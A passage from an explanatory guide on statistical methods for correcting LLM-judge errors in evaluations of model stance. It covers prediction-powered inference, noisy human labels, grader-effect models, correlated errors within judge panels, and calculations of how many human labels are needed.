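Egami and colleagues show that highly accurate labels can still produce misleading results. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, the uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common different labels were in real datasets, using 100 human labels for each. On a set of texts about misinformation, the language model was 78% accurate and its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 points. Correcting the estimate with the human labels removed the bias and gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. Adding the model's labels therefore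 reduced the error about as much as adding 35 human labels would have. On toxic language, where the model was only 57% accurate, adding its labels barely reduced the error.

The main drawback of this method is that confidence intervals are wider once they account for judge error. Baumann and colleagues tested it and a similar method, and both greatly reduced false differences. But they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than mixing human and model labels without a correction did. An evaluator who wants to find small differences between models will need a larger human sample.

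### Bias in the human labels

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. If the coders label one in ten *against* answers as *for*, a model whose answers are evenly split will have a corrected score of 55%, and a larger sample will only narrow the interval around 55%. When political groups read an answer differently, the corrected result reflects the reading of whichever group supplied the labels.

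*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) simulated 50,000 texts, with two imperfect coders labelling about a tenth of them. When the standard correction used the coders' majority label, it underestimated a true effect of 1 by at least 0.4, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. Majority voting didn't help because both coders tended to mislabel the same difficult texts.

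Their remedy uses an expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct for the judge's errors. The expert reviews a random part of the human-labelled sample, with a higher probability of review where the coders disagree. In the simulations this removed the bias, and when the coders' labels were reasonably informative, the estimates were more precise than those from the expert's labels alone.

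At the rates that worked well in Chew and Williams's simulations, an evaluation with 10,000 answers would need human labels for 1,000 to 2,000 of them, and an expert would review between a tenth and a quarter of those labeled answers. Chew and Williams acknowledge that the expert's own bias remains. One expert is unlikely to be enough on a political topic.

### Estimating grader effects together with the results

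Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose analysing the judge and the tested models at the same time. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Several graders, including people, score answers from several models, and a statistical model splits each score into parts:

score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + effect of this grader on this model

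The sum is a position on a continuous scale, and the method estimates the cut-off points that divide this scale into the rubric's ratings. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

The formula separates harmless judge errors from harmful ones. Suppose people give two models an average of 3.0 on a five-point stance scale. If a judge gives both models 3.4, its grader effect is +0.4 and the comparison between the models is still right. If it gives one model 3.4 and the other 3.0, the last term in the formula captures the 0.4-point gap, which an ordinary evaluation would report as a difference in lean. The own-family effect described earlier is a simple version of this term.

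An evaluator with many graders can group them into people and automated judges, then estimate both the average difference between the groups and each grader's own tendency. The estimate for a grader who scored only a few answers relies partly on data from the rest of their group.

The same approach can explain a low agreement coefficient. In one of the paper's simulated examples, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, meaning the graders agreed less than they would by chance. Removing each grader's constant tendency to score high or low raised alpha substantially, so most of the disagreement came from these tendencies, which wouldn't change the ranking of models.

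All of the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works, not how biased real judges are. The analysis can find only the effects that the evaluator includes in it. Without human scores, it can show that graders differ but not which is closer to the truth. Using the method mainly requires statistical expertise, though the UK AI Security Institute has released the software. The institute's *LLM judges on trial* adds that the method can handle pass–fail labels and counts as well as ratings.

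### How much a panel of judges adds

With independent errors, a majority vote among three judges would lower the error rate as much as the vote over three paraphrases did above. Real judges share many of their errors, which makes a panel worth much less. Researchers estimate its value with

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine, which makes it worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items out of about 1,000, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

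Repeated votes from one model add very little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of a Qwen 3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, three copies provide only as much information as 1.03 independent judges. Judges from different model families still made correlated errors when they all used the same prompt.

A panel of judges can also make a result look too certain. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, so counting every vote as separate evidence understated the variance by a factor of 2.85. An interval reported as ±3 points should have been about ±5.

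Panels of judges are therefore most useful in consistency evaluations, where random errors create false changes and a majority vote removes many of them. They do little to correct a bias that most of the judges share. Three judges cost about three times as much as one, and in a large evaluation, spending the extra money on human labels might improve accuracy more.

### Reporting the result under each judge

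An evaluator who has already run several judges can publish the result under each of them with almost no extra work. Readers can then see whether a finding depends on the judge, as three of Timoneda's did. Baumann and colleagues also recommend choosing the models and prompts before the analysis and reporting every combination, which makes it much harder to select a convenient one.

Comparing results from a second judge is a good way to find fragile results, but it can easily miss errors that both judges share. In Fiedler's biology case, the second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also placed the more accurate model 11.5 points behind the less accurate one. A table showing both judges' results would have made the wrong conclusion look well supported.

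### How many human labels are enough

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what share of a model's answers are *for* a policy, to within 5 percentage points. The judge has labelled 10,000 answers, with the same 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity as before, and the model is in fact evenly split. The evaluator will correct the result by simple subtraction, as in prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the margin of error for this as

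margin = 1.96 × √(v₁ / n + v₂ / N)

Here n is the number of human labels and N is the number of judge labels. The variance of the judge's labels is v₂, or 0.575 × 0.425 = 0.244. The variance of the judge's errors is v₁. The judge wrongly labels 10% of all answers *for*, which counts as +1, and 2.5% *against*, which counts as −1. The average error is 0.075, so

v₁ = 0.10 + 0.025 − 0.075² = 0.119

For a margin of 0.05, the evaluator needs n = 191 human labels. Without the judge, v₁ would be the variance of the human labels, 0.25, and the evaluator would need 385.

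| Margin of error | Human labels without the judge | Human labels with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 191 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 569 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,499 |

Estimating the difference between two such models to within 5 points takes about 400 labels for each model, or 800 in total. Each topic that the evaluator reports separately also needs its own sample.

A better judge saves much more work. If it recognised 95% of the answers on each side, 80 human labels would be enough for a margin of 5 points. Evaluators don't know these rates in advance, so they need to estimate them from a small pilot sample before deciding how many answers people should label. If the pilot shows that the judge mislabels a quarter of the answers on each side, v₁ is 0.25 for an evenly split model, and simple subtraction saves no human labels.
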